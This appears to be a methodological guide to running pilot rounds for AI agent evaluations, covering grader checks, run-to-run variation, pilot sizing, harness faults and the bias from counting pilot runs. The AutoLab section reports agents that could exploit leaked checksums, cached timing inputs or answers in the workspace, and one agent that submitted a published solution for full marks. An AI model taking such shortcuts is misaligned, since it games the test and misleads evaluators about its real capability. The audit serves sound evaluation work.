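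Any evaluation that uses a model as grader can use its pilot runs to check the model's grades against human judgment. People who know the subject grade a selection of runs without seeing the model's verdicts. The selection should include passes, failures and borderline cases from every agent. At least two people should grade the same runs, because their disagreements show where the rubric is too unclear for a model to apply reliably.

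Overall agreement can be misleading, because if only 10 of 100 runs deserve to pass, a grader that fails everything agrees with people 90% of the time. It is better to calculate the two error rates separately. Suppose people pass 30 runs and fail 70, and the grader passes 27 of the first group and 7 of the second. The grader then passes 90% of the good runs and 10% of the bad ones. These percentages are estimates of a and b in the formula for wrong verdicts, and they show how much the grader will shrink the measured differences between agents. The evaluators should also calculate them for each agent, since one agent's writing style may affect the grader's verdicts in its favor.

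Anthropic recommends a clear rubric, with a separate model call for each quality the grader judges. It also suggests letting the grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information for a verdict, which discourages it from inventing one. If the harness then stores "Unknown" as a failure, the score will again include runs that the grader did not judge.

Evaluators who adjust a grader's prompt until the grader agrees with their human verdicts need to do a final check on fresh runs, because the prompt may fit only the examples used to adjust it. They need to check again if they change the model behind the grader, even if the prompt stays the same.

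### Unscored rounds before DARPA's final

The AI Cyber Challenge rehearsed on a much larger scale. Its organisers held internal rounds from January to March 2025, followed by three unscored exhibition rounds with growing numbers of tasks and larger budgets. As in the final, teams could not touch their systems during a round. Afterwards, each team received the data collected from its own system and could use them to improve it (DARPA, 2025). Zhang, Park and colleagues, who include both organisers and competitors, report that both sides found problems in these rounds and made changes that prevented failures in the final.

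Competitors' accounts describe some of the problems. In *Two-year Recap* (lkmidas, 2025), a member of the team 42-b3yond-6ug recalls that the first exhibition round was far larger than any of the team's own tests. Programs that searched for crashes by trying huge numbers of inputs stopped halfway because their collection of inputs had become too large to compress and unpack in time. The team added a component to shrink the collection, but it was too slow for the second round, which was larger still. In that round, the system also hit limits on model requests, and its message queue crashed under the load. Team Atlanta, which won the final, also had token limits, exhausted quotas and unexplained outages during the exhibition rounds.

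The semifinal a year earlier had no such rounds. 42-b3yond-6ug's system did nothing on one or two of the five challenges because of build errors the team had never tested for. The team concluded that it needed much more testing.

The rehearsals could not test changes made after them. The organisers announced their final rules on duplicate submissions only around the end of the third exhibition round. In response, 42-b3yond-6ug wrote two new components for checking and submitting patches, with little time to test them. In the final, a bug in its patch submission system held its patch score to 14.2 points, compared with 171.0 for the winner. The bug may well have been in the new components, but neither account confirms this.

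Team Atlanta's *Atlantis Infrastructure* describes a fault that three official and four internal rehearsals had missed. The system was not allowed to alter the programs used to test for crashes, so it blocked changes to any file with "fuzz" in its path. A few hours before the deadline, the team tried its system with the organisers' real interface and found that every project folder had "ossfuzz" in its name, so the system wrote no patches. The team fixed the bug within an hour and later found that the projects in the final did not have this prefix. The bug might therefore have done no harm, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

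The final lasted about 143 hours. Two strong competitors showed no activity after the third and fourth of its seven phases, and another system crashed when it ran out of resources. These failures belonged in the scores because the systems themselves caused them. Zhang, Park and colleagues conclude that stability and accuracy decided the result.

### Run an agent against itself

Even when everything works, the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Evaluators can measure this variation with an A/A comparison, which runs an identical agent twice on the same tasks. Renor did this with the agent that had no reminder. It solved 25 of 48 tasks in the first set of runs and 28 in the second. Nine of the 48 outcomes changed, six from fail to pass and three from pass to fail.

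This rate shows how large a real improvement must be before the evaluation is likely to detect it. Let d be the share of tasks whose outcome changes and n the number of tasks. When two equally good agents each attempt every task once, a task adds +1, −1 or 0 to the difference between their totals. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then approximately

√(d/n) = √(0.1875/48) ≈ 0.063

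A real difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 18 percentage points, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The study would probably have missed a 10-point improvement, which many developers would be glad to have.

The estimate is uncertain because it depends on only nine changes. A 95% interval for the share of tasks that change runs from about 10% to 32%, so the smallest detectable difference could be anywhere from 13 to 23 points.

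Renor's main results show that such variation can mislead. On the first 48 tasks, the agent with the reminder solved 29 and the agent without it solved 25, an apparent gain of 8.3 points. On 50 further tasks, the agent with the reminder solved 18 and the agent without it solved 23. The totals over all 98 tasks were 47 and 48, so someone who had stopped after the first set might have adopted a feature that made no measurable difference.

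Renor made this comparison with runs from the counted round. Making it in a pilot would leave time to change the plan. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, so with 98 tasks a difference must still be about 12 points to be detected, and detecting 5 points would take nearly 600 tasks. Repeating each task several times also helps, because it averages out some of the luck in single runs.

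The comparison can also reveal faults in the harness. If the second set of runs scores much higher than the first, something other than the agent may have changed, such as files left behind by earlier runs. Renor's second set had three more solved tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce.

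## How large must a pilot be, and what can a clean one miss?

A pilot can expose only the faults that occur in it, so a small pilot will probably miss a rare one. Let p now stand for the share of runs that a fault strikes, and suppose it strikes each run independently of the others. One run escapes the fault with probability 1 − p, and n runs all escape it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

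1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Viechtbauer and colleagues (2015), in *A simple formula for the calculation of sample size in pilot studies*, solve this for the size of the pilot. To see the fault with confidence c, evaluators need

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

In the article's example, each study participant has a 5% chance of running into a problem, such as misinterpreting a question. For 95% confidence, the formula gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, so the pilot needs 59 participants. The same arithmetic applies to agent runs.

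| Share of runs the fault strikes | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 99% |
| 10% | 29 | 88% |
| 5% | 59 | 64% |
| 2% | 149 | 33% |
| 1% | 299 | 18% |

At 95% confidence, 20 clean runs still allow a fault rate of nearly 14%. A fault that affects 13.9% of runs has a one in twenty chance of not appearing in 20 runs, because 0.861²⁰ ≈ 0.05. The quick approximation 3/n gives 15% for 20 runs and 6% for 50. The pilot trial *Does radiographic imaging for spinal pain in patients receiving chiropractic care change patient outcomes?* aimed for 50 patients, to detect problems that affect at least 6% of them, and set a minimum of 20, which would detect problems that affect at least 15%.

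The bound also limits how far a fault can move the score. A fault that affects 14% of runs can move it by up to 14 points, while 299 clean runs lower the limit to one point. The bound applies to each agent separately. If three agents share 60 clean runs equally, a fault that affects only one of them could have appeared in only 20 runs.

The formula holds only if someone notices the fault whenever it occurs. If checks catch only a share q of the affected runs, evaluators must replace p with pq. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* tested an automatic auditor, a language model that searches stored runs for shortcuts. On a science benchmark, the auditor caught 29 of the 38 hand-labeled transcripts in which the agent had copied its answer from the source paper. At that rate, detecting a fault that affects 5% of runs requires about 77 runs instead of 59. For a fault that is visible only in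 transcripts, n is the number of transcripts someone has examined.

### Coverage matters more than repeats

Many harness faults break the assumption of independence because they belong to a particular task. A wrong reference answer affects every run on its own task and no run on any other. Suppose that 5 of 100 tasks have such a fault and the evaluators choose 20 tasks at random for the pilot. The probability that they miss all five is

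(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32

The first factor, 80/100, is the chance that one faulty task is among the 80 left out. The next, 79/99, is the chance that a second is left out if the first was, and so on.

Running each of the 20 tasks five times makes 100 runs, but the chance of missing all five faulty tasks stays at 32%. The formula for independent runs would give 0.6%. The table compares four ways to allocate 100 runs. In its last column, the fault appears in only half of the runs on a faulty task, perhaps because it depends on how the agent approaches the work.

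| Pilot of 100 runs | Chance of seeing no fault, if it strikes every run on the five tasks | Chance of seeing no fault, if it strikes half of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, 10 runs each | 58% | 58% |
| 20 tasks, 5 runs each | 32% | 33% |
| 50 tasks, 2 runs each | 3% | 9% |
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 0% | 3% |

If a fault occurs equally often on all tasks, spreading the pilot runs across many tasks is as likely to catch it as repeating a few tasks. Spreading them takes more set-up work, and it can miss problems caused by files left over from an earlier run on the same task. A few immediate repeats are enough to check for those.

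Including every faulty task also takes a much larger pilot than including just one. A random pilot of 45 of the 100 tasks has a 95% chance of including at least one of the five faulty ones, but a pilot needs 99 tasks for a 95% chance of including all five. For faults in individual tasks, sampling is therefore a poor substitute for checking the whole set.

A script can submit the reference solution and an empty answer to each of 100 tasks, which takes only 200 gradings. The evaluators can then use real agents to test what scripts cannot, ideally with one run on every task. If they can run agents on only 20 tasks, choosing tasks that cover each task type, tool and grader is better than choosing at random.

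A pilot can also miss a problem that occurs only in a configuration it leaves out. On HAL, the grader graded only 51% of the runs with the Generalist scaffold, so five independent runs with that scaffold would have had a 97% chance of including an ungraded one. No number of runs with the Tool-Calling scaffold could have exposed the way the Generalist ended conversations.

A fault can also affect only one model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on safety questions, most of them multiple-choice. Llama 4 tended to reason at length before answering, so a scorer that took the first answer it found could mistake part of the reasoning for the final choice. Taking the last answer instead raised Llama 4's score on a bias benchmark from 76.7% to 93.0% but made no material difference to the other five models. A pilot without Llama 4 would have given little reason to prefer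 either rule.

Evaluators can cover tasks and configurations with the same runs. With 100 tasks and five configurations, they can assign 20 different tasks to each configuration and cover everything in 100 runs. These runs can still miss a fault that occurs only when a particular task and configuration are combined. Ruling out such faults would take 500 runs, one for each pair, even if the faults appeared every time.

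The paths through the grading code need testing too. A run can end in a pass, a fail, an empty submission, an unreadable file, a timeout or a crash, and each ending may run different code. A small pilot may not produce any timeouts or unreadable files. A script can force each ending in a few minutes, and the evaluators can then check what the harness stores.

### Faults that more runs will not reveal

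Some faults cannot occur under the conditions of the pilot, so p is zero there and rises only in the counted round. Load is the simplest case. Suppose a model provider accepts 100 requests a minute and each agent sends 8. Ten agents running at once send 80 requests a minute, which is within the limit, but twenty would send 160 and exceed it. Repeating the ten-agent pilot would not reveal this fault. Several faults in Kim's materials study did not appear in a rehearsal that used two agents instead of sixteen.

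Short pilot runs can also miss faults that appear only after many hours. If a run writes half a gigabyte of logs an hour to a 20-gigabyte disk, the disk fills after 40 hours. Twenty ten-hour pilot runs total 200 hours of testing, but none reaches hour 40. Evaluators need at least one full-length run, or they can trigger such faults sooner by giving the pilot a smaller disk or a lower request limit. A reduced limit shows how the harness behaves when it reaches the limit, but not whether the real limit is high enough.

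Runs that share a possible cause of failure are not independent. If a provider has an outage one day in ten, 59 runs on a single afternoon amount to one observation of whether the provider is down. Spreading the pilot over several days gives such a fault more chances to appear.

#### A different model

A clean pilot is evidence only about how the harness works with the models tested. In Gringras's study, a configuration error capped every reply at 1,024 tokens, although the plan allowed 2,048 when a scaffold was in use. On one benchmark, 42% of Gemini 3 Pro's logged final replies were at least 1,000 tokens long, compared with under 2% of GPT-5.2's. A pilot of 20 GPT-5.2 runs would have had about a 29% chance of producing even one reply that long, so the limit could easily have seemed high enough. A few runs with Gemini would have shown that it was tight.

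Evaluators can catch problems by running a short pilot with each new model before it enters the counted round. The pilot can be small because they are looking mainly for problems that affect a large share of that model's runs, such as rejected settings or cut-off replies. Fourteen runs have a 95% chance of showing a problem that affects one run in five.

#### A shortcut that no agent used

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* examined the 36 tasks of AutoLab, a benchmark of long research and engineering jobs, and found that 24 left a shortcut open. The abstract describes this result as evidence of "exposures and reward hacking", but agents did not take the shortcut in all 24 tasks.

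In one task, the agent had to write a fast program that matches records from two tables. The environment contained the expected number of matches and a checksum of the correct output, so a program could have returned both without doing any matching. The agent wrote a real matching program and never read the stored values. In another task, the agent had to write a program that sorts 50 million numbers as fast as possible. The harness used the same numbers in all five timed trials, so a program could have saved its first result and reused it. The agent didn't use this shortcut either.

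Another task was meant to test the agent's ability to search for a network of 60 comparisons that sorts 16 inputs. The agent instead submitted a published solution and received full marks. In a fourth task, the correct answers to the final test were in the agent's workspace, and it is unclear from the record whether the agent used them.

If every agent in a pilot ignores a shortcut, the shortcut does not distort their scores, the transcripts look sound, and the evaluators may keep the task as it is. A later agent may then take the shortcut and appear far more capable. Twenty clean runs put an upper bound on how often the pilot's agent is likely to take the shortcut, but not on how often another agent would. A stronger model may be better at finding hidden files, or it may just be more likely to look for them.

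Evaluators therefore have to inspect what an agent could do as well as what the pilot agents did. They can list the files an agent can read, check whether timed inputs change between trials, and search the internet for published solutions. Of the 24 open shortcuts, 19 came from files or settings that the agent should not have seen, or from weaknesses in the timing and scoring. Such mistakes often recur across tasks, so finding one is a good reason to check the other tasks for it. The paper recommends a new audit whenever the tasks, agents, harness or scoring change.

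The audit also found an image-model task in which two sections of a configuration file disagreed, which could force a score of zero whatever the agent did. A pilot run could miss this fault if the agent failed for an ordinary reason, but running a reference solution would expose it.

### A pilot of the wrong test

A pilot can run without errors even when its tasks measure the wrong thing. Gringras studied whether a model's safety scores, including those for sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user's opinions), change when the model works inside a scaffold. An engineering pilot covered about 5% of the cases, roughly 130 for each configuration. Gringras used it only to validate the pipeline and discarded its data before the analysis.

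This was good practice, and the pilot was not especially small. By the formula, 130 independent runs have a 95% chance of revealing any fault that affects at least 2.3% of runs. Yet all 500 items in the registered sycophancy test had the same fault. They came from a collection of questions about AI systems, such as whether the model has a self-attention mechanism, a standard component of language models. A model can get such a question wrong, but its answer can't show sycophancy because the question doesn't include a user's opinion to agree with.

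The pipeline could send each of these questions, extract the chosen letter and compare it with the answer key as intended. More pilot runs would only have confirmed this.

Gringras noticed the mistake after data collection had begun. An addendum to the registered plan added 500 items in which a user gives an opinion and the model must choose whether to agree. Gringras kept the original items as a control, to see whether scaffolds affect factual recall.

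The problem was hard to see in the scores. When called directly, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 49.2% on the original items and 49.0% on the new ones. The scores diverged only under a scaffold called map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, has the model answer each separately and combines the answers. With it, the score rose to 60.0% on the original items and fell to 32.2% on the new ones. Under the original label, the study would have reported that this scaffold made the model less sycophantic, but the proper items suggested that it made the model more sycophantic.

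Someone could have found this mistake by reading a few items and asking what a sycophantic answer to each would be, without running a model. Evaluators can make this check a formal step of the pilot. For each type of task, a person who did not choose the items writes down what a pass would show and how an agent without the skill could still pass. This is a judgement about meaning, so no number of successful runs can replace it.

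The late additions also had faults. All 2,000 replies planned for Gemini 3 Pro on the new sycophancy items came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another 66 records, from GPT-5.2, contained the prompt for a different item. Gringras excluded both groups. Since every reply in the first group came from the wrong model, checking the recorded model name in a single run could have revealed the error.

Gringras later tested three production agent frameworks with a separate scorer written under some time pressure. This scorer looked for a capital letter standing alone, so it read the pronoun in a reply that began "I can determine" as answer I. One framework usually produced long replies and another usually produced a single letter, so the bug caused much of an apparent 48-point gap between them. Fixing the bug reduced the gap to 15 points. The main study's scorer did not have this bug because it accepted only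 letters that were among the answer choices.

In the same extension, the software left the answer choices out of the bias questions, so no model ever chose "unknown". This at first looked like strong evidence that the frameworks increased bias. Gringras found both faults by reading the exact prompts and replies. Re-analysing the results under many statistical assumptions had not revealed the scoring bug. Both faults were in code outside the main pipeline, so evidence that it worked did not apply to them.

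### Why small pilots are a poor guide to effect sizes

Evaluators may also want to use a pilot to estimate how much better one agent is than another, and then use that estimate to choose the size of the counted round. Medical researchers have warned against this for years. Kraemer and colleagues (2006) support pilots for other purposes, but argue in *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations* that this use is likely to lead researchers to abandon studies worth doing and to make the studies they do carry out too small. *Pilot Studies*, guidance from the US health research centre NCCIH, lists estimating effect sizes for sample-size calculations among the most common misuses of a pilot.

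An example with two agents shows how both outcomes arise. Suppose one agent truly solves 50% of its runs and the other 60%, and a pilot gives each of them 20 independent runs. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(0.5 × 0.5/20 + 0.6 × 0.4/20) ≈ 0.16

The observed difference will therefore usually fall between −21 and +41 points. In nearly a third of such pilots, the better agent does not score higher.

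The counted round needs about 385 runs per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the true 10-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the pilot happens to show a 20-point difference, the same calculation gives only about 90 runs per agent, which would have about a 27% chance of detecting the true difference.

A limited budget makes this worse. Suppose the evaluators can pay for at most 100 runs per agent and go ahead only if they calculate that this is enough. With scores near the middle of the scale, the pilot then has to show a difference of about 20 points, twice the true one. Roughly two pilots in three will fall short, and the evaluators will drop a comparison that was worth making. The other third will overestimate the difference, even with correct arithmetic, and lead to a counted round with less than a 30% chance of success.

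Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, use "follow-up bias" for the bias that comes from following up only the promising pilots. In their simulations, studies planned from small pilots did not reach the intended power, even when researchers published every result. Part of the shortfall came from statistics that overestimate the effect in small samples. A better statistic removes some of that error but not the follow-up bias.

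Gringras's exploratory work, separate from the engineering pilot, measured how accuracy on a bias benchmark changed when a scaffold strongly prompted the model to check for bias. The first probes used 50 items per condition, and a later experiment used 300.

| Model | Change with 50 items | Change with 300 items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +4.0 points | −2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −12.0 points | −12.3 points |
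| GPT-5.2 | −22.0 points | −13.0 points |

The probes were almost exactly right for DeepSeek, overstated the effect for GPT-5.2 and had the wrong sign for Opus. Nothing in the small samples showed which result to trust. A study sized to detect the 22-point drop in GPT-5.2's probe would have had only about a third of the runs needed to detect a 13-point drop.

It is safer to base the number of runs on the smallest difference that would change a decision. If a 5-point improvement would justify switching to a new agent, the evaluators choose enough runs to detect 5 points, whatever difference the pilot showed. The pilot can still show how much a run costs, how long it takes and, roughly, how much results vary by chance when an agent is compared with itself. The evaluators can plan with the upper end of the range for that variation. If this requires more runs than the budget allows, they know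 before the counted round starts that it can detect only larger differences.

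## What goes wrong when pilot outcomes are counted?

Pilot runs cost about as much as counted ones and produce scores that look the same, so evaluators may want to count them. Doing so can mislead evaluators if they wait to see the scores before deciding whether the pilot counts, rank agents on a handful of pilot runs, or test an idea on the same runs that suggested it. They can avoid these mistakes and still count some pilot runs, but only if they write the rules before the pilot starts.

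### Deciding afterwards whether the pilot counts

Suppose a team compares a new agent with an old one, and the two are equally good. The team uses a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate, so the test shows a difference in one such comparison out of twenty. The team runs a small comparison and publishes the result if the test shows a difference. Otherwise, it calls the runs a pilot, adjusts something and tries again.

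Each attempt has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in k attempts is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

The rate is 9.75% with two attempts and 22.6% with five. It rises more slowly when attempts reuse earlier runs (last column), because those attempts are not independent.

| Attempts | Chance of a false alarm, if each attempt uses only new runs | Chance of a false alarm, if each attempt keeps the earlier runs and adds an equal number |
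|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 14.2% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 19.3% |

The last column describes someone who checks the results every so often and stops when they look good. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, writes that laboratory researchers usually do this secretly and without adjusting their error rate.

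A single agent's score can rise in the same way. Suppose an agent solves half of its runs on average, and the evaluators hold a pilot of 20 runs and a counted round of 80. They add the pilot to the result only if its score is above 50%. Qualifying pilots average about 61%, which raises the average combined score to about 52%. When the pilot doesn't qualify, the score averages 50%, so the reported score is too high on average.

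The team may believe in good faith that it is discarding a faulty rehearsal. Most pilots expose some fault, and people look harder for faults when the score disappoints them, as they do when making corrections after a counted round. The team therefore tends to have a sound reason for leaving out a pilot that scored badly.

Dropping part of the data after seeing the outcomes can do even more damage than repeating the whole comparison. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* simulated its own rule for deciding whether a changed coding agent had beaten the original. When the change had no effect and tasks were interchangeable, the changed agent passed in less than 2% of simulations. When the simulated evaluators dropped the worst tasks after seeing the outcomes, it passed in 32% of simulations with 72 tasks and 41% with 200, so using more tasks did not prevent the problem.

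### Ranking agents on pilot scores

The same study tried three ways to improve a small coding agent: changing its instructions, changing how it edited files, and adding a helper agent. The last two attempts began with pilots meant to find versions that did not work.

In the file-editing pilot, six versions each tried the same 15 tasks once and solved 3, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7 of them, an average of 34%. The best version solved four more tasks than the worst. If all six had been equally good, with a 34% chance of success on every run, the gap between best and worst would still have averaged between four and five tasks.

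This calculation probably overstates the role of luck, because most tasks in the study had the same result every time an agent tried them. Some of the gap may have been real, but one run per task is not enough to tell how much. The pilot also did not include the unmodified agent, so even the best score was not evidence of an improvement over it.

Two of the six versions went on to a larger test. The pilot leader, with 7 of 15, solved 18 of 96 runs, while the unmodified agent solved 21. A version that had scored 6 in the pilot solved 22. These gaps are also small enough to be luck, so the larger test does not prove that the pilot leader was worse, but it does show that the lead in the pilot was weak evidence of a better version.

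The helper-agent pilot nearly misled the researchers in the opposite direction. Two early versions solved 2 and 3 of 16 tasks, while the unmodified agent solved 4. The researchers repaired both versions, and the one that had solved only 2 became the strongest candidate in the study. If they had used the pilot to eliminate low scorers, they would have dropped that version.

#### Why the leader looks better than it is

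Each attempt then had a screening stage, in which the new versions and the unmodified agent each tried 48 tasks twice. The version with the most solved runs became the candidate for a final test on other tasks.

A screening leader has usually had some good luck, because luck is part of the reason it came first. Suppose k versions are all exactly as good as the unmodified agent, and chance alone gives each total a standard deviation of σ. The best of the k versions will then lead the unmodified agent by an average of

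cₖ × σ

where c₂ ≈ 0.56 and c₅ ≈ 1.16. The researchers estimated σ at 2.1 percentage points from repeated runs of the unmodified agent. The best of two equal versions would therefore lead by 1.2 points on average, and the best of five by 2.4.

| Change to the agent | Versions screened | Leader's advantage in screening | Chance of at least this lead if all versions were equal | Gain on new tasks |
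|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 5 | +6.2 points | 9% | −0.35 points |
| File editing | 2 | +1.0 points | 59% | −0.39 points |
| Helper agent | 2 | +5.2 points | 10% | +4.10 points |

In the first screening, all five new versions beat the unmodified agent, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because all five were compared with the same baseline score. The unmodified agent solved 19 of 96 runs in that screening, versus 21 and 20 in the other two. If it had solved 21, every lead would have been about two percentage points smaller.

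#### The final tests

Before each final test, the researchers fixed the candidate, tasks, analysis and passing rule. The candidate had to gain at least 3.45 points, equal to two of the 58 tasks on the competition's public leaderboard. The estimated chance of a result this strong without a real improvement had to be at most 2.5%. This estimate grouped tasks from the same software project, because they tend to succeed or fail together. The rule also required gains in at least three projects and limited extra time and errors.

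No candidate passed, and the screening leads disappeared. The candidate with new instructions solved 62 of 288 runs, while the unmodified agent solved 63. The candidate with the file-editing change solved 101 of 512, while the unmodified agent solved 103.

Counting the screening runs would have turned the candidate's loss of 0.35 percentage points into a gain of 1.3. Across both stages, the candidate with new instructions succeeded in 87 of 384 runs and the unmodified agent in 82. All of that gain comes from the screening runs, which were used to select this candidate.

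The helper-agent candidate came much closer, succeeding in 118 of 512 runs compared with 97. Its gain was large enough, but the estimated chance of so strong a result without an improvement was 4%, above the 2.5% limit. The new version was very probably better on these tasks, since the gap was 2.9 times the standard deviation expected from repeated runs. Whether the improvement would carry over to other software projects is less clear, because three of the 19 projects, with 27 of the 128 tasks, contributed most of the net gain.

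"Not confirmed" is therefore a fair verdict, but the helper agent may still be useful. The researchers had estimated beforehand that a test of this size would detect a true gain of 3.45 points only about half the time. They had also used the same 128 tasks for the file-editing candidate and built the helper-agent candidate after seeing that result, so a further test would need new tasks.

Ranking versions properly would have taken about 830 runs of each on tasks like those in the screening, more than the 512 in the final test. The study recommends keeping the screening small and using it to remove broken versions and choose among the rest.

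### Testing an idea on the runs that suggested it

Evaluators often notice something unexpected in a pilot, such as an agent doing better when another program checks its work. This is a good reason to run a test, but the pilot cannot also be that test, because the evaluators chose the hypothesis to fit the pilot runs.

Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, candidly describes this mistake. The study concerned an agent that looks for security flaws in a practice application and reports what it finds. Moutesidis wanted to know which of the system's controls affected the reports. The pilot compared the complete system with four versions that each lacked one control, with three runs of each, or 15 in total.

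The first write-up called the main comparison "clean". Moutesidis then asked a language model to review the pilot and try to refute the result, and it found several problems.

Moutesidis wrote the scoring rules after looking at the results of the 15 runs. The rules sorted findings by keywords taken from the titles in those runs and marked any finding without a keyword match as false. In 7 runs, the system's own log recorded a finding as real, but the scoring rules marked a finding with the same title as false.

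Correcting how the pilot assembled evidence for the grader moved the complete system from the worst score to the best, while the scores of the version without a checking stage stayed the same. The corrected evidence may well have been fairer, but the result depended heavily on a part of the procedure that was still changing.

**A striking pattern was no better than chance.** Every run of the complete system had scored above every run of the version without the checking stage. With three runs each, there are 20 equally likely ways to choose which three of the six runs score highest:

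6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

Two of the 20 equally likely orderings put all the runs of one configuration above all the runs of the other, so chance alone produces a perfect separation in one comparison out of ten. Five configurations can be paired in ten ways. If none of the controls had any effect, Moutesidis should therefore have expected about one perfect separation, and there was one.

One configuration's instructions revealed the experiment by telling the agent that it was reproducing a "controlled arm". This might have changed the agent's behavior, so the results could not show the effect of the missing control.

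**The write-up counted a missing measurement as a zero.** The pilot included a decoy computer that the agent was not supposed to contact. The write-up reported no contacts in 15 of 15 runs, but one run had no measurement, so the correct result was no contacts in 14 runs and one unknown. This raises the upper limit on the contact rate only slightly, from about 18% to 19% at 95% confidence. However, the unmeasured run was the first run of the complete system, when an unexpected problem may have been more likely.

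The pilot was still useful as a rehearsal. It exposed five faults in the system's code, none of which depended on the disputed scores. It also showed Moutesidis how to design a better test.

The follow-up examined only the checking stage, with ten runs of the complete system and ten without that stage. Moutesidis fixed in advance the outcomes, statistical tests and rules for excluding runs. Each run started from a clean state, and a random schedule mixed the two configurations. The instructions did not mention an experiment. One main outcome, the number of findings removed before the final report, required no judgement about whether a finding was true.

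With ten runs each, chance would produce a perfect separation only once in about 92,000 comparisons. The new runs did not separate perfectly on the accuracy of the reports. The median share of findings judged genuine was 47% for the complete system and 35% without the checking stage, but the two ranges overlapped. The difference was therefore in the same direction as in the pilot, but much less clear. Another language model judged the findings, and the planned human check was still pending.

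### Discarding sound runs also has a cost

The simplest protection is to leave every pilot run out of the result, but this can be expensive. The runs on the HAL leaderboard cost about $40,000, so discarding a pilot a tenth as large would waste about $4,000 that might otherwise pay for repeated runs to make the result more precise.

Fresh tasks can also run out. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* started with 579 usable coding tasks and used 479 of them in at least one experiment. Because 68 of the remaining 100 came from a single software project, those 100 could not support another final test of the same kind.

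*Informing efficient randomised controlled trials* (Avery, Williamson and colleagues, 2017) defines two kinds of pilot for medical trials. An external pilot is a rehearsal whose outcomes stay out of the main trial's data. An internal pilot is the first part of the trial itself, and its outcomes may contribute to the final analysis.

#### How an internal pilot works

Researchers need to know how much results vary before they can calculate how many patients to recruit for a clinical trial, but they often have only a guess. Wittes and Brittain (1990), in *The role of internal pilot studies in increasing the efficiency of clinical trials*, proposed using the first part of the trial as an internal pilot to improve the guess.

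Researchers first specify the design, the hypothesis, the acceptable error rate and the smallest effect that would matter, as *Exact test size and power of a Gaussian error linear model* (1999) explains. They guess the variation and use it to calculate a provisional sample size. After collecting a set proportion of the data, they estimate the variation again and recalculate the sample size. The final analysis uses all the data, including the first part.

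Agent evaluators could do the same. Suppose they want to compare two agents that each attempt every task once. If the agents' outcomes differ on a share d of the tasks, the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference D is roughly

n = 2.8² × d / D²

The evaluators want to detect a 10-point difference and guess that d, the share of tasks on which the outcomes differ, is 20%, so they need 157 tasks. After 60 tasks, the outcomes differ on 18, or 30%, which raises the number needed to 235. They keep the first 60 and add 175 instead of starting again.

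They only need to know that the agents differed on 18 tasks, not which agent won them. A program can report that number while hiding the scores. Hiding them matters because lengthening the evaluation when results vary a lot is very different from lengthening it when the favoured agent is behind.

#### How much the error rate can rise

Keeping the pilot data can affect the false-alarm rate even when everyone follows the rules. In a simulated example, Wittes and Brittain found that keeping the data had a negligible effect on that rate and could considerably increase the chance of detecting a real difference. But Wittes, Schabenberger and colleagues later warned in *Internal pilot studies I* that the usual test may produce too many false alarms when researchers recalculate the sample size from data that show which treatment each patient received.

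The increase in the false-alarm rate can be small. For one type of cancer-screening trial, *An internal pilot design for prospective cancer screening trials* calculated a maximum rate of 5.64% instead of 5%, and a stricter threshold of 4.38% brought it back within the 5% limit. *Controlling test size while gaining the benefits of an internal pilot design* (Coffey and Muller, 2001) developed other tests that account for the revised sample size. These figures apply to particular medical designs, so evaluators should simulate their own plan before relying on a similar result.

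Changing the sample size because of the observed difference between treatments is much more controversial. *Adaptive trial designs*, a review of trials that change as they proceed, reports concerns about false positives and exaggerated effects. People who know the rule for changing the sample size might also work out from the new size which treatment is ahead. A developer who learned this way that their agent was losing might press for changes.

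#### Deciding whether to continue

Like an external pilot, an internal one can show whether a trial is practical. Avery and colleagues recommend setting the criteria for continuing beforehand. In one of their examples, a trial of three operations for severe obesity, the team predicted that 60% of referred patients would be eligible and that 30% of them would initially agree to take part. In fact, 74% were eligible, but fewer joined than predicted. The team revised its recruitment estimates and continued, a decision that did not depend on which operation worked best.

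An internal pilot is less suitable while the procedure is still changing. *Pilot and feasibility studies* notes that researchers usually run one after resolving most practical questions, perhaps through an earlier external pilot. The team running a Swiss trial of an online course for doctors will keep its pilot data only if the pilot leads to no substantial changes in the plan, procedures or measuring instruments (*Does the I-CARE e-learning programme improve primary care physicians' competence*).

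Agent evaluations often fail this condition at first, because an early pilot usually leads to repairs. A second pilot, run after the repairs, is more likely to meet it. Kim's materials study followed a similar pattern, excluding a long rehearsal from the result but counting the launch test.

### Two studies that treated their pilots differently

Huyut (2026) ran one pilot of each kind in *The Harness Is the Model*. The study tested whether a scaffold (Huyut calls it a harness) affects how well a banking agent follows rules. Four models each worked with five scaffolds on 156 cases in a simulated bank, for 3,120 runs in total. Huyut had fixed the hypotheses, outcomes and statistical tests before any run.

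The first pilot had 560 runs, and the agents handled between 97.3% and 100% of cases correctly with every scaffold. The tasks were too easy to show much difference between scaffolds, because none could score more than 2.7 points above the worst.

Huyut made the cases more realistic before the main evaluation. The manual grew from eleven sections to forty, customers gave calendar dates instead of numbers of days, some made several requests at once, and every customer sent a second message. The models, scaffolds, outcomes and hypotheses stayed the same. Huyut left the 560 pilot runs out of the result because they came from a different test.

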